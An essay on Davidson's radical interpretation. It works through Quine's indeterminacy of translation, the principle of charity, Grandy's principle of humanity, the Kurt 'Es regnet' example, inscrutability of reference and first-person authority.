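# Radical interpretation and the asymmetry between interpreter and interpreted

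## Radical interpretation and the differences between the two positions

Radical interpretation is the task of working out what someone believes, wants and means, starting with no knowledge of any of the three. The American philosopher Donald Davidson (1917–2003) described it in *Radical Interpretation* (1973), building on a thought experiment by his mentor W. V. Quine. Hardly anyone faces the task in this pure form, but Davidson cared about it because he thought seeing how it could succeed would show what meaning and belief are.

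Radical interpretation involves an interpreter, who attributes beliefs, desires and meanings, and a subject, the speaker, animal or system to which he attributes them. Philosophers call beliefs, desires and intentions propositional attitudes because each is directed at a proposition. One can believe that it is raining, for example, or want it to be. The interpreter already has a language, standards of good reasoning and some knowledge of his own mind, but he knows the subject only through his evidence. Davidson and some of his critics disagree about how serious a problem this difference is.

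### Why belief and meaning come together

Gross (2012), in *Davidson, first-person authority, and the evidence for semantics*, adapts an example from Davidson. A woman accepts the sentence "A is green" about an object A. The interpreter, whose language sounds much like hers, had expected her to say "A is blue". He can conclude either that she has the colour wrong or that she has it right and her word "green" also covers the blues nearest to green, since her acceptance of the sentence fits both explanations.

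Which sentences a person accepts depends on both what she believes and what her words mean. Davidson called the result a "vector of two forces" (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson*). An interpreter who knew either her beliefs or her meanings could work out the other, but the radical interpreter knows neither. So, as Davidson put it in the abstract of *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974), the theory has to interpret the speaker's utterances and specify her beliefs simultaneously.

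The interpreter can start from the attitude of holding true, which means accepting a sentence as true. A traveller can often see that a villager accepts a sentence even when the traveller has no idea what it is about. An interpreter might therefore detect this attitude before he understands a word.

### From Quine to Davidson

Quine's version concerned translation. A linguist meets a speaker of a wholly unknown language, a rabbit runs past, and the speaker says "Gavagai". The linguist guesses that this means "Lo, a rabbit". He tests the guess by asking "Gavagai?" when another rabbit or an owl is in view and watching whether the speaker assents or dissents. Quine allowed no other kind of evidence. In the preface to *Word and Object* (1960), he called language "a social art" and reasoned that we learn it entirely from cues that other people can also observe, so nothing hidden could justify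 matching one meaning with another.

The evidence is thin because whenever a rabbit is present, so are an undetached part of a rabbit and a brief temporal stage of one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* explains that a linguist who translated "gavagai" as "undetached rabbit-part" would find the same assents and dissents in his favour as one who translated it as "rabbit". Several translations therefore fit all the evidence, which is underdetermination. Quine also held the stronger thesis of indeterminacy, that no fact makes any of these translations the right one, so even a linguist with unlimited powers could not discover which was right.

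Davidson kept Quine's outsider but changed what the outsider does, as Ludwig (2011) describes in *Donald Davidson*. Davidson's interpreter ties sentences to events in the world he shares with the speaker, rather than to stimulation at the surface of the senses, as Quine's translator does. Quine avoided psychological vocabulary, but Davidson thought that nobody could understand speech without treating the speaker as a rational agent with reasons for what she does. Quine's translator produces a manual that pairs sentences with sentences, but a person could learn from such a manual that two foreign sentences match and still understand neither. Davidson's interpreter instead produces a theory of truth, in which he uses his own sentences to say how the world must be for the speaker's sentences to be true.

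Davidson states it in T-sentences, which have the form "S is true in language L if and only if p". For example, "Schnee ist weiss" is true in German if and only if snow is white. The form comes from the logician Alfred Tarski, who required that the sentence in the place of "p" translate S. Davidson could not assume translation, since it was part of what he wanted to explain, so at first he required only that the T-sentences be true. This requirement is too weak, because it also allows the T-sentence "'Schnee ist weiss' is true in German if and only if grass is green", which is true but doesn't give the meaning of the German sentence. He then required that the T-sentences, taken together, best fit the evidence about what speakers hold true. The case of Kurt and "Es regnet" illustrates this procedure.

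But evidence about what someone holds true still reflects both her beliefs and what her words mean. Davidson separated the two with the principle of charity, which requires the interpreter to treat the subject as largely consistent and largely right by the interpreter's own standards. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy divides the principle into coherence and correspondence. Coherence is the assumption that she reasons logically. Correspondence is the assumption that she believes roughly what the interpreter would believe in her place, above all about what is in front of them both. With her beliefs provisionally fixed, he can work out what her words mean. He can still find her mistaken about particular things where her history makes a mistake likely, but he cannot find her mistaken about nearly everything, because then he would have no grounds for taking her sounds to mean anything.

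In *Radical Interpretation*, Lewis (1974) reframed the problem by asking how all the physical facts about a man called Karl determine the facts about his beliefs, desires and meanings. His question was "how do the facts determine these facts?", not how anyone could discover them. He treated Davidson's problem as one part of his own.

### Finding out about a mind and fixing what is in it

There is an ambiguity in Lewis's question that recurs throughout the subject. The weaker claim is only that interpretation is how we find out about other minds. This allows for thoughts that no interpreter will ever discover, just as there can be illnesses that no doctor will ever diagnose. The stronger claim is that interpretation determines what minds contain, so there can be no thoughts that every possible interpreter would be unable to discover.

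Davidson wanted the stronger claim, the core of which Gross calls "exhaustion". This is the claim that the evidence open to a radical interpreter settles every fact about meaning, both by determining the facts and by making it possible to know them. If this is right, two theories that fit all the evidence equally well each capture everything there is to capture, so underdetermination implies indeterminacy without further argument.

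Interpretivism is the corresponding view about attitudes, on which having an attitude consists in being correctly interpretable as having it. Gildenhuys (2006), in *Interpreting the Self*, compares a belief to the length of a ruler, which is a property we attribute to the ruler and not an item we might find inside it. Byrne, in *Interpretivism*, states the view more cautiously, as the claim that a person believes that p if and only if an ideal and suitably informed interpreter would be disposed to attribute that belief to her, and that we can know this equivalence a priori (without investigating anyone). The interpreter's information must not include the person's beliefs, or the claim is trivial.

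Byrne also denies that his formula explains what beliefs are made of. Attributing a belief is itself believing something, so belief appears on both sides of the "if and only if". Gildenhuys, by contrast, takes interpretivists to mean literally that a belief is whatever the best scheme of interpretation would attribute. Defenders of the literal version have more to explain, because they must also account for the interpreter's own beliefs.

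Byrne has a useful test for whether a philosopher is an interpretivist, which is whether the interpreter can be dropped from the theory without loss. He counts Davidson as an interpretivist because Davidson's theory needs the interpreter. He doesn't count Lewis as one, because Lewis's all-knowing observer of Karl is just a vivid way of asking which facts determine which, and the theory works without him.

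According to Ludwig, Davidson gets from the modest claim to the strong one by arguing that the radical interpreter's position is the basic position of any speaker towards any other. If so, whatever an interpreter must assume to succeed is part of what it is to have a language and thoughts. Charity is then a condition on having a mind as well as a rule for interpreters, and one consequence is that no speaker can be massively wrong about her surroundings.

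One can use the method every day without taking this large step. In a book that Gross discusses at length, Ernest Lepore and Ludwig found no persuasive argument in Davidson for the exhaustion claim. They allowed that the choice between the positions may depend on how well each fits everything else we are inclined to believe. There is also some doubt about what "interpretation" refers to. *What is interpretation?* (2014) distinguishes the hypothetical construction of a theory of truth from what people do when they talk, and concludes that neither yields a theory of meaning.

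An asymmetry between interpreter and interpreted could have different effects depending on whether interpretation fixes the facts about the subject's mind or is only a way of finding them out. A badly placed interpreter who is only finding out the facts gets them wrong but doesn't alter them. If interpretation fixes the facts, though, a peculiarity of the interpreter's position might affect what they are.

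### Five differences between interpreter and subject

The interpreter writes his theory in his own language. Every T-sentence quotes the subject's words on the left and uses the interpreter's words on the right. If the subject draws a distinction the interpreter has no words for, he must extend his language or lose the distinction. *First-Person Constraints on Meaning* calls the subject's language, as it appears in the theory, "the product of radical interpretation not the object of it".

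The interpreter also applies his own standards. Davidson wanted the theory to credit the subject with coherent thinking, true beliefs and good desires, and he assumed that the interpreter would judge all three. Lewis imagined the objection that these are only our opinions, and replied, "Better we should go by an opinion we don't hold?" The reply is fair, but it shows only that the interpreter has no alternative. A subject who reasons well by some other standard will still seem to him either confused or mistranslated.

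The two positions also differ in self-knowledge, since the subject does not ordinarily interpret herself. Gildenhuys points out that the subject can say what she believes without consulting her own speech or behaviour as evidence, and that she is usually right. The presumption that she is right is called first-person authority. Gildenhuys adds that when the subject says "I believe that the shop is shut", she commits herself to the shop's being shut, whereas an interpreter who reports her belief makes no commitment about the shop.

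The two positions also differ in their evidence. The interpreter must work out which sentences the subject holds true from her behaviour and their shared surroundings. Byrne objects that holding a sentence true is already an attitude, and a method meant to discover attitudes should not begin with one. Ludwig reads Davidson as taking the attitude for granted at an intermediate stage, on the assumption that plainer behavioural evidence could support it. The interpreter's evidence includes sentences that the subject would accept even if she never utters them, but it excludes what goes on inside her head. Gross thinks psycholinguistics and neuroscience may provide evidence about meaning that neither party has, since the interpreter cannot readily observe it and the subject cannot reach it by reflection. So the subject does not simply have all of the interpreter's evidence plus more.

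Finally, the interpreter must form beliefs about the subject, and so must have a mind, but the procedure does not require the subject to form beliefs about the interpreter. This hardly matters between two adult speakers, because they can change places. The theory then uses the former subject's language and standards, and the former interpreter speaks with authority about himself. A subject that cannot interpret in return cannot change places with the interpreter. Davidson came to think that a creature can have thoughts only if another creature reacts both to the same object and to the first creature's reactions, which makes this difference more important than it looks.

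### What it would take to undermine the method

These differences undermine radical interpretation only if they make the method go wrong. A doctor is in a very different position from her patient, for example, but that alone doesn't undermine medicine. A difference could make radical interpretation go wrong in four ways.

Radical interpretation would be unable to start if the interpreter needed some of the knowledge he was looking for before he could make a first guess. The principle of charity is meant to prevent this by supplying provisional beliefs for a subject whose beliefs nobody knows yet. But the interpreter also has to know, for example, that there is a rabbit in front of him, and some philosophers argue that he can know this only if he already understands one mind, his own.

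Radical interpretation might yield no single answer. Davidson accepted that it often would, and compared the rival theories to scales of temperature. If one person says it is 50 degrees Fahrenheit and another says it is 10 degrees Celsius, they do not disagree. Ludwig doubts that the comparison holds. Several scales can serve equally well because numbers have more structure than temperatures do, so some choices about how to match them are arbitrary. The interpreter uses his own language as we use numbers, so his language would have to be richer than the subject's. Yet a third person, whose language is no richer than the interpreter's, could interpret the interpreter in the same way and also find several equally good theories. Gross is not convinced that the interpreter's language has to be richer. A structure that can be mapped onto itself in more than one way would also allow several equally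 good measurements, and nobody has shown that a language could not be like that. I would not call the analogy refuted, but it needs more defence than Davidson gave it.

An interpreter might attribute his own way of thinking to the subject. Quine saw this risk in his own example. In a passage that *Quine's Argument Against the Idea of Linguistic Rules and/or Knowledge* reproduces, he remarks that a linguist who takes a native's word to mean whole rabbits assumes that the native is "enough like us" to have a short word for rabbits and none for rabbit stages. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, and it is often harmless because the native probably is enough like us. The interpretation fails when the beliefs it attributes depend on the interpreter's opinions instead of the subject's. One can check for this by imagining a second interpreter who has the same evidence but different opinions.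 If the second interpreter would attribute different beliefs to the subject, the attributions don't show what she believes. Byrne observes that a theory which appeals to an ideal judge can avoid this dependence on the interpreter by modelling the judge on human beings as they actually are. Everyone then gets the same verdict, but that does not make it correct for a subject who is very unlike a human being.

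Lastly, the method might leave out facts about the subject. Byrne discusses Christopher Peacocke's example of a brainless human body controlled by a computer on Mars. The computer has a vast but finite list of what a typical human would do given any past history and present stimulation, so the body behaves just as a person would. Peacocke holds that the body has no propositional attitudes. Byrne finds that debatable, and adds that if inner facts of this sort do matter, we can simply include them in the interpreter's evidence. It is much harder to see how to fix the method if it leaves out something that only the subject is in a position to know.

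Having several equally good interpretations is harmless only if they leave out no fact about what the speaker means. Suppose that both readings of the word used by the woman who accepts "A is green" fit all the evidence there could ever be. If she still means only one of them, both theories omit that fact and one of them is false. If there is no such fact, the difference between the theories is as harmless as the difference between two temperature scales. Davidson needs the exhaustion claim to show that there is no such fact, so he cannot use the harmlessness of the plurality as evidence for that claim. His critics cannot assume the point in dispute either. Gross objects that when Lepore and Ludwig insist that one of two equally well supported interpretations might still be the right one, they have so far rejected Davidson's view without arguing against it.

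## Kurt and "Es regnet": a theory written in the interpreter's language

In *Radical Interpretation*, Davidson gives the example of a man called Kurt who says "Es regnet". A German speaker knows that Kurt has said that it is raining. Davidson asked what an interpreter who knows no German could find out that would justify the same conclusion. He answered by building up from a single observation to a theory of the whole language.

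### From one observation to a theory

The interpreter starts with the fact that Kurt, who belongs to the German speech community, holds "Es regnet" true at noon on Saturday, when it is raining near him. This proves very little, because other things may also be happening then, such as church bells ringing. So the interpreter watches Kurt and his neighbours in wet and dry weather until he can support the generalisation that any German speaker holds "Es regnet" true at a time if and only if it is raining near that speaker at that time. He then treats the generalisation as evidence for a T-sentence: "Es regnet" is true in German, when a speaker x utters it at a time t, if and only if it is raining near x at t. The T-sentence has to mention the speaker and the time because someone in Hamburg can say "Es regnet" truly while someone in Munich says it falsely.

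The generalisation is about what people accept, whereas the T-sentence is about what is true, and people sometimes accept falsehoods. As Ludwig explains, charity lets the interpreter provisionally treat the conditions under which speakers accept a sentence as the conditions under which it is true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy goes through the same steps with "Gavagai!" and a rabbit. The T-sentence for "Es regnet" connects German directly with the weather, though only someone who understands English can learn any German from it.

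No list of T-sentences could cover a language, because a German speaker can understand endlessly many sentences. The interpreter therefore needs axioms for words and for ways of combining them. Davidson had the interpreter look for logical structure first. If Kurt accepts "S und T" exactly when he accepts both S and T, then "und" probably means "and". The interpreter uses patterns like this to fit his own logic onto Kurt's language. Next he identifies predicates, using sentences that speakers accept or reject depending on what is around them. He leaves until last the sentences that speakers accept whatever is around them, or disagree about.

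A small piece of the finished theory, modelled on a fragment of French that Ludwig works through, might have these axioms:

1. "Wilt" refers to Wilt.
2. A name followed by "ist groß" is true if and only if what the name refers to is tall.
3. Two sentences joined by "und" are true together if and only if each of them is true.

Suppose the interpreter considers "Wilt ist groß und es regnet", which he has never heard. The sentence is true if and only if both halves are, by axiom 3. The first half is true if and only if Wilt is tall, by axioms 1 and 2, and he already has a T-sentence for the second half. So the whole sentence is true, when x utters it at t, if and only if Wilt is tall and it is raining near x at t. He can check whether Kurt accepts it under those conditions. If Kurt doesn't, the interpreter must either change an axiom or decide that Kurt has made a mistake.

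Even a theory that passes every such check might not give the meanings. Ludwig reports an objection that John Foster and Brian Loar raised in 1976. If we replace "it is raining near x at t" in the T-sentence for "Es regnet" with "it is raining near x at t and 2 + 2 = 4", the new T-sentence is true if the old one was, because the addition is always true. It also yields the same predictions, even though Kurt was not talking about arithmetic. Ludwig thinks that requiring the theory to hold for future and merely possible utterances as well doesn't help, since 2 + 2 would still be 4. Davidson relied on the further requirement that the theory as a whole make the best sense of the speaker, so much depends on what counts as making good sense of someone.

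### Kurt under the sprinkler

An invented case shows how the interpreter's standards can lead him to a wrong translation. Kurt accepts "Es regnet" during nine showers. On a tenth occasion he steps outside at night, feels drops, and accepts it again, but the water is coming from a sprinkler behind a hedge. If the sentence means that it is raining, Kurt has one false belief. If it means that water is falling, he has none. An interpreter who simply maximises agreement with Kurt will therefore choose "water is falling", although the sentence actually means that it is raining.

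More evidence helps less than one might expect. Suppose Kurt now looks over the hedge, sees the sprinkler, and rejects "Es regnet" while the water is still falling on him.

| Occasion | Kurt's response | If it means "it is raining" | If it means "water is falling" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine showers | Accepts | Right nine times | Right nine times |
| Sprinkler out of sight | Accepts | Wrong | Right |
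| Sprinkler in view | Rejects | Right | Wrong |

Each interpretation now gives Kurt one false belief in eleven, so counting errors doesn't favor either interpretation. Yet one error is much more plausible than the other. Anyone might mistake an unseen sprinkler for rain, but hardly anyone would deny that water is falling while watching it fall on himself.

Richard Grandy made this difference the basis of a rule in *Reference, Meaning, and Belief* (1973). His principle of humanity requires the interpreter to attribute to the subject a pattern of relations among beliefs, desires and the world that is as similar as possible to the interpreter's own. In Grandy's example, Paul arrives at a party and says "The man with a martini is a philosopher". The man Paul can see is drinking water from a martini glass and is not a philosopher. The only man at the party with a real martini is out of sight and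 happens to be a philosopher. An interpreter who maximised agreement would attribute to Paul a true belief about this second man, whom Paul has never noticed. An interpreter who followed the principle of humanity would attribute to him a false belief about the man in front of him, which is obviously the belief he has.

The principle of humanity also accounts for Kurt's case. On the first ten occasions, it gives the interpreter no reason to prefer "water is falling", because a person in Kurt's position would naturally think that it was raining. On the eleventh, it gives the interpreter a strong reason to prefer "it is raining". Davidson moved some way towards this view. The encyclopedia calls his talk of maximising agreement misleading, since he allowed for reasonable mistakes, and Ludwig notes that Davidson's later version of the principle of correspondence is closer to Grandy's principle.

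Under the principle of humanity, the interpreter still uses himself as the standard for Kurt, but the standard is now his way of thinking instead of his beliefs. A second interpreter, from a desert town where almost all falling water comes from sprinklers, would not expect a man who felt drops in the dark to think of rain. He can correct for this by learning that Kurt grew up in Hamburg, and then both interpreters will expect the same mistake. But neither can correct in the same way for his general idea of how people get from experience to belief, because he needs that idea to make any use of Kurt's history. People who disagree about almost everything still learn from experience in much the same way, so the repair is a real improvement for human subjects. But it would mislead an interpreter whose subject learned very differently, and he might not notice.

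### Rabbits and shadows

"Es regnet" is easy to translate in one respect, because English has a sentence that does the same job. Quine's "gavagai" is harder because English has too many candidates, among them "rabbit" and "undetached rabbit-part". Quine argued that the linguist can't settle the matter by pointing to the rabbit's ear and then its foot, and asking whether this is the same gavagai as that. To ask the question, the linguist would first have to translate the speaker's expression for "is the same as". If he translates it as "belongs with", he should expect a "yes" from someone talking about rabbit-parts. The linguist's evidence concerns whole sentences. According to the encyclopedia, no behaviour directly supports one way of dividing them into words and assigning each word its job.

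In *The Inscrutability of Reference* (1979), Davidson used names to make the same point in a more general form. *Measuring the Mental* (Rogonyan, 2016) sets out the example. Assume that everything casts exactly one shadow and that no two things share one. On the ordinary theory of Kurt's language, "Wilt" refers to Wilt and "ist groß" applies to tall things. On a rival theory, "Wilt" refers to Wilt's shadow and "ist groß" applies to the shadows of tall things. "Wilt ist groß" is then true if and only if Wilt's shadow is the shadow of a tall thing. Since Wilt's shadow belongs to nothing else, this holds if and only if Wilt is tall. So the sentence is true under the same conditions on both theories.

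The argument also works without shadows, using any function *f* that pairs each thing with one thing and never pairs two things with the same one. Where the ordinary theory has a name refer to *a*, the new theory has it refer to *a*'s partner, *f(a)*, and each predicate applies to the partners of the things it applies to in the ordinary theory. The partner of *a* is among the partners of the tall things exactly when *a* is tall. The same reasoning works for predicates that relate several things, such as "loves". Every sentence keeps its truth condition and its logical relations to other sentences, and there are as many theories of this kind as there are such functions.

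The rival theorist can accept that people say "Wilt" because of Wilt and not his shadow, and still hold that a name refers to the shadow of whatever prompts people to use it. Davidson concluded that the choice between the theories makes no difference. On his view, a word by itself has no meaning beyond what it contributes to the truth conditions of sentences, and both theories get those right.

Rogonyan considers this sort of indeterminacy fairly trivial, and thinks it is more serious when two theories differ on whether a whole sentence is true. The woman who accepts "A is green" is one case. Kurt becomes another if he never looks over the hedge and no other evidence decides the matter. His remark under the sprinkler is then true on one theory and false on the other.

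### Temperature scales and sentences that differ

Davidson meant his comparison with temperature to cover both sorts. To set up a scale, one chooses a temperature to call 0 and another to call 100, and these choices fix all the rest. Fahrenheit and Celsius are related by the formula F = 1.8C + 32, so temperatures of 10, 20 and 30 degrees Celsius are 50, 68 and 86 degrees Fahrenheit. On both scales the second temperature lies halfway between the other two, which is a fact about temperature. The second number is twice the first only because of the choice of scale, since 68 is not twice 50.

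Davidson held that meaning, too, is whatever stays the same across all the theories that fit the evidence. He thought the words "the Earth moves" in "Galileo thinks that the Earth moves" describe Galileo's state in the way that "15 degrees" describes the state of a room. Galileo need not have any special object before his mind, just as the room need not contain the number 15.

Ernest Lepore and Ludwig deny that the interpreter can look at his theories in this way. Their argument, which Gross quotes, is about a speaker whose word might mean "rabbit" or "squirrel", but it works equally well for Kurt. On one theory "Es regnet" means that it is raining, and on the other it means that water is falling. The interpreter knows that "it is raining" and "water is falling" do not mean the same in English. If a sentence means that p and also means that q, then "p" and "q" must mean the same. So the two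 theories can't both be right. To accept both, the interpreter would apparently have to treat two of his own sentences as equivalent when he knows they differ in meaning. This problem doesn't arise with temperature, because the two readings are of the same temperature.

Davidson knew a version of this objection that doesn't mention meaning, and credited it to the philosopher Ian Hacking. If "Es regnet" is true if and only if it is raining, and also true if and only if water is falling, then it is raining if and only if water is falling. That is false when the water is falling from a sprinkler. Gross observes that this version works only when one of the rival theories' truth conditions for a sentence can hold without the other. It doesn't work against the theory about shadows, since Wilt is tall if and only if his shadow is the shadow of a tall thing.

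Davidson replied that every theory of truth is a theory for some language, and that it is a mistake to assume an utterance belongs to only one language. "Es regnet" can be true in language A if and only if it is raining, and true in language B if and only if water is falling, without contradiction. The interpreter may treat Kurt as a speaker of either, provided he adjusts the beliefs he attributes to Kurt. If Kurt speaks A, he had a false belief about rain that night, and if he speaks B, he had a true belief about water. Lepore and Ludwig answer that if both theories are correct for the language Kurt speaks, his one language would be identical to two different languages. Gross objects that what language someone speaks depends partly on what his words mean, so a philosopher who thinks meaning is indeterminate should also deny that Kurt speaks exactly one language.

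This seems to be the best reply. It lets the interpreter keep distinguishing "it is raining" from "water is falling" in his own English, since he claims only that either sentence, together with suitable beliefs, can be used to keep track of Kurt equally well. But it makes "Kurt means that it is raining" incomplete, like "the temperature is 50" without a scale. Gross also expects serious obstacles to working the idea out. And the interpreter must be prepared for Kurt to say the same things about the interpreter's words that the interpreter accepts about Kurt's.

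### Kurt interprets the interpreter

Kurt can use the same procedure to interpret his interpreter. He notices that the interpreter accepts "It is raining" when it rains, generalises over English speakers, and writes a T-sentence with the English words in quotation marks and his own German words after them.

The exchange removes two of the differences between the positions, since Kurt has shown that he can interpret and each man now has the same kind of evidence about the other. The difference in language becomes reversible, because either language can be used to interpret the other. The exchange can also expose a bad translation. If the interpreter renders "Es regnet" as "Water is falling", and Kurt, working independently, renders "Water is falling" as "Wasser fällt", they have not returned to the original sentence, and one of them needs to revise his translation. However, if the interpreter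 shifts every reference from things to shadows and Kurt shifts every reference back, they will return to the original sentence without detecting either shift.

The difference in standards shrinks where the two men are alike. Kurt can bring the interpreter to the dark doorway, let the hidden sprinkler wet him, and find that he too says "It is raining". This is evidence that they make the same mistakes in the same circumstances, as the principle of humanity assumes. But reversing roles cannot correct a mistaken standard that both men share. The difference in self-knowledge also remains, although each man now has that advantage over the other.

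Lepore and Ludwig object that the comparison with temperature works only if the interpreter's language is richer than the subject's. Their objection is stronger when Kurt does some interpreting too, because he also has several theories of the interpreter, and English and German cannot each be richer than the other.

There are two ways to avoid this problem. Rogonyan argues that a temperature corresponds to a single mental state, not to a whole language as the critics assume. English has many sentences that can describe one of Kurt's beliefs, and German has many that can describe one of the interpreter's, so neither language has to be richer. Gross's earlier doubt about whether a measure has to be richer than what it measures suggests the other way. For example, one can number an endless row of evenly spaced posts with the positive and negative whole numbers, starting from any post. Every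 such numbering puts the posts in the right order, although the order of the numbers is no richer than the order of the posts.

These replies refute the charge that the comparison leads to absurdity, but they are less effective against a worry Ludwig raises in a reply to commentators on his book with Lepore. The interpreter thinks that his rival theories differ because he knows what he means by his own words, and he did not learn this by observing himself. He is certain that he distinguishes a rabbit from its parts, so it seems fair to him to ask which of them Kurt is talking about. But Kurt will have theories of English on which the interpreter's word "rabbit" refers to rabbit-parts, and the interpreter will be tempted to say that those theories are false. Whether he is entitled to say so depends on what kind of authority a speaker has over her own meanings.

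### Interpretation without a shared language

Linguists do sometimes learn a language from people they share no language with. The American linguist Kenneth Pike did this in front of audiences, working with a speaker of a language he didn't know. He spoke Mixtec, an indigenous language of Mexico, to avoid falling back on English. He held up leaves and sticks, varied their number, acted out simple events, and wrote down what the speaker said. By the end of the session he could describe some of the language's sounds and grammar. Daniel Everett has given similar demonstrations while speaking Pirahã, the Amazonian language he is known for studying.

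These demonstrations make it hard to believe that nobody can break into the circle of belief and meaning. Pike did so much as Davidson recommended, by assuming that the speaker was right about the stick in front of them both. But unlike Davidson's interpreter, he had the speaker's help. She had agreed to take part, understood that a man holding up a stick wanted a word for it, and tried to supply one, so she was interpreting his gestures while he interpreted her words. Pike also assumed that she would name the stick and not its surface or its shadow, and nothing in a successful session could have shown him otherwise. The demonstrations are therefore good evidence that human beings can interpret one another, but they give very little support to the claim that behaviour alone determines what people mean.

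Ludwig's doubt about the radical interpreter's evidence concerns this missing help. When Kurt accepts "Es regnet", rain is falling, but there are also clouds overhead, drops striking the ground, and light from the drops reaching his eyes. His acceptance is correlated with all of these, at least in ordinary conditions. The interpreter naturally picks the rain and treats the rest as background. Ludwig points out that the interpreter could instead pick one of the other conditions and treat the rain as background, and that if he did this systematically he might arrive at a very different theory of German. To the interpreter, these theories are about different conditions in the world, so it seems to him that the evidence doesn't settle which is correct.

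Piers Rawling, one of the commentators, raises a further difficulty. Charity requires most of Kurt's beliefs to be true, which seems to presuppose a definite set of beliefs, but rival theories may differ on which of his states are beliefs. Ludwig suggests on Davidson's behalf that charity could apply within each theory separately, so that most of the states a theory counts as beliefs must be true. He adds that Davidson would still be treating talk of beliefs as little more than a useful instrument, which fits badly with much else that Davidson wrote.

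According to Ludwig, Davidson can rule out massive error only if any speaker can interpret any other speaker in any environment. Lepore and Ludwig accept only that, for any speaker, there is some speaker in some environment who could interpret him correctly. This weaker claim is enough to make language public, and it is the most that Pike's and Everett's demonstrations could support. Ludwig would explain how interpretation succeeds by also assuming that the people we interpret are like us in certain psychological respects. That would rule out most of the strange correlations, since other people tend to notice what we notice. But an interpreter who relies on this assumption uses his own mind as a guide to Kurt's, and Davidson's interpreter was supposed to succeed without such a guide.

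## "Wagner died happy": the speaker's authority over what she means

Suppose a woman says "I believe that Wagner died happy". Like anyone else, she knows what she believes without interpreting herself, and her listeners presume that she is right. They wouldn't presume this if she told them what her brother believes. According to interpretivists, her believing that Wagner died happy consists in being correctly interpretable as believing it. One might therefore expect her to learn what she believes by noticing that she keeps saying "Wagner died happy" and working out what she probably means by it.

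Davidson tried to explain this presumption in *First Person Authority* (1984). He could not accept Descartes's explanation, that the speaker looks into a private inner space, because no interpreter could find out what was in it. He also rejected the behaviourist explanation, which Gildenhuys summarises as the claim that we are more often right about ourselves because we spend more time observing our own behaviour. But we usually know what we believe without observing ourselves. P. F. Strawson had pointed out that we need evidence to apply the word "believes" to other people but not to ourselves. Davidson thought this described the difference correctly but did not explain it.

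### Evidence, transparency and authority

Gildenhuys finds three differences, in evidence, transparency and authority, between a person's relation to her own beliefs and her relation to other people's. She takes them from everyday conversation because philosophers can reject someone else's theory of self-knowledge more easily than they can deny how people talk.

The difference in evidence shows when someone asks "How do you know?" We can support the claim that Jane believes a man is a murderer by saying that she ran away when she met him in a dark alley, but we would hardly support the claim that we believe it ourselves by saying that we had observed ourselves running away. People do occasionally argue from their own behaviour, but it sounds odd. Gildenhuys imagines a woman who insists that her husband is too sensitive to kill anyone. Her friends point out that she acts as if he were guilty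 of murder, and she eventually says she must believe he is guilty, since she finds herself behaving fearfully around him. Her friends will think that she is in conflict with herself, or has temporarily lost touch with what she thinks, rather than treat this as a confident report.

The same thing happens when nothing serious is at stake. A friend notices that ten of the last fifteen chocolate bars a woman bought were Tex bars, and suggests that she must think they taste best. He will be surprised if she agrees only because of what she has bought, since he expects her to settle the question in some other way. We accept this kind of inference more readily when it is about past beliefs. A person who has forgotten what she thought at the time can reasonably say that she must have believed a man was a murderer, because she remembers running away from him.

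Transparency concerns what a person thinks about when she says what she believes. To decide whether she believes that leopards are dangerous pets, she considers what leopards eat and whether anyone can train them, not herself. Her answer commits her to a view about leopards, so if she says yes, she would sound absurd adding that they are harmless.

Authority is the presumption that the speaker is right. Other people can set it aside only if they have a reason, as they do with the woman with the sensitive husband. Authority doesn't follow from the difference in evidence, because a person might form opinions about her own beliefs without any evidence and usually be wrong. She might also be right nearly always because she observed herself very carefully, in which case she would have authority but still rely on evidence. So explaining why we presume that speakers are right doesn't automatically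 explain how they manage without evidence.

### Davidson's argument

Davidson thought that the difference in what people know about beliefs comes from a difference in what they know about meanings. His argument goes roughly as follows:

1. The speaker and her listener both know that she holds the sentence "Wagner died happy" true.
2. Anyone who knows this, and also knows what she means by the sentence, knows what she believes.
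3. The listener has to rely on evidence about what she means, and he may get it wrong.
4. The speaker does not have to rely on such evidence. She cannot state the truth conditions of her utterance any better than by repeating it: it is true if and only if Wagner died happy.
5. An interpreter must presume that a speaker generally knows what she means, because otherwise there would be nothing for him to interpret.
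6. So there is a presumption that the speaker knows what she believes, and no such presumption favours the listener.

An imagined misunderstanding makes the fourth step easier to follow. Suppose the speaker is talking about her late dentist, who was named Wagner, and a listener thinks she means the composer. He will be wrong if he says that her utterance is true if and only if Wagner died happy, because he uses "Wagner" to refer to a different man. The speaker cannot go wrong in this way, because she uses "Wagner" in stating the truth conditions just as she used it in her original remark. The listener has no guarantee that repeating her words is his best way of saying when her utterance is true.

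The fifth step concerns speakers in general. If a woman applied "happy" to anything at all from one moment to the next, with no idea what she was doing with the word, it would have no meaning in her speech, not even one she had failed to grasp. An interpreter who finds any meaning in her words is therefore already treating her as someone who mostly knows how she uses them.

Davidson allowed that a speaker can be wrong about what her own words mean, and he denied that either she or her listener knows their meaning "in a special or mysterious way". The listener relies on what would be a difficult inference if he spelled it out, whereas the speaker doesn't need one, even when she is mistaken.

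But a speaker can state a sentence's truth conditions by repeating it, even if she doesn't understand it. A boy who hears "The senator prevaricated" on the news and doesn't know the verb can truly say that the sentence is true if and only if the senator prevaricated. He has stated the truth conditions as well as the newsreader could, but he doesn't know what the sentence means. So the fourth step shows why a speaker cannot mismatch her words with their truth conditions, but it doesn't show that she understands them. The argument depends on the fifth step for that.

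### Presuming authority and explaining it

Gross reports that Lepore and Ludwig attack the fifth step because the need to assume something does not explain why it is true. A banker has to assume that her borrowers will mostly repay her, or she could not lend, but they don't repay because she assumes it. Similarly, an interpreter may have to assume that speakers know what they mean, but that would not explain how they know it.

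Davidson has an answer if he can move, as Ludwig describes, from what radical interpretation must assume to what being a speaker consists in. Authority would then be a condition of being a speaker, so it would be no coincidence that every speaker has it. But this doesn't explain how speakers meet that condition, just as the fact that a marathon runner must be able to run 26 miles doesn't explain how she does it. The answer also relies on the strong claim that interpretation fixes the facts about minds, so it can't help anyone who doubts interpretivism because of first-person authority.

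Lepore and Ludwig think there is a more direct reason to presume self-knowledge. We count something as an agent only if it is largely rational, and they argue that a rational agent's behaviour expresses its knowledge of what it thinks. A man who wants coffee and goes to the kitchen to make some must, on this view, have some grasp of what he wants. They do not offer this as an explanation either. They think first-person authority is too fundamental to explain in terms of anything more basic.

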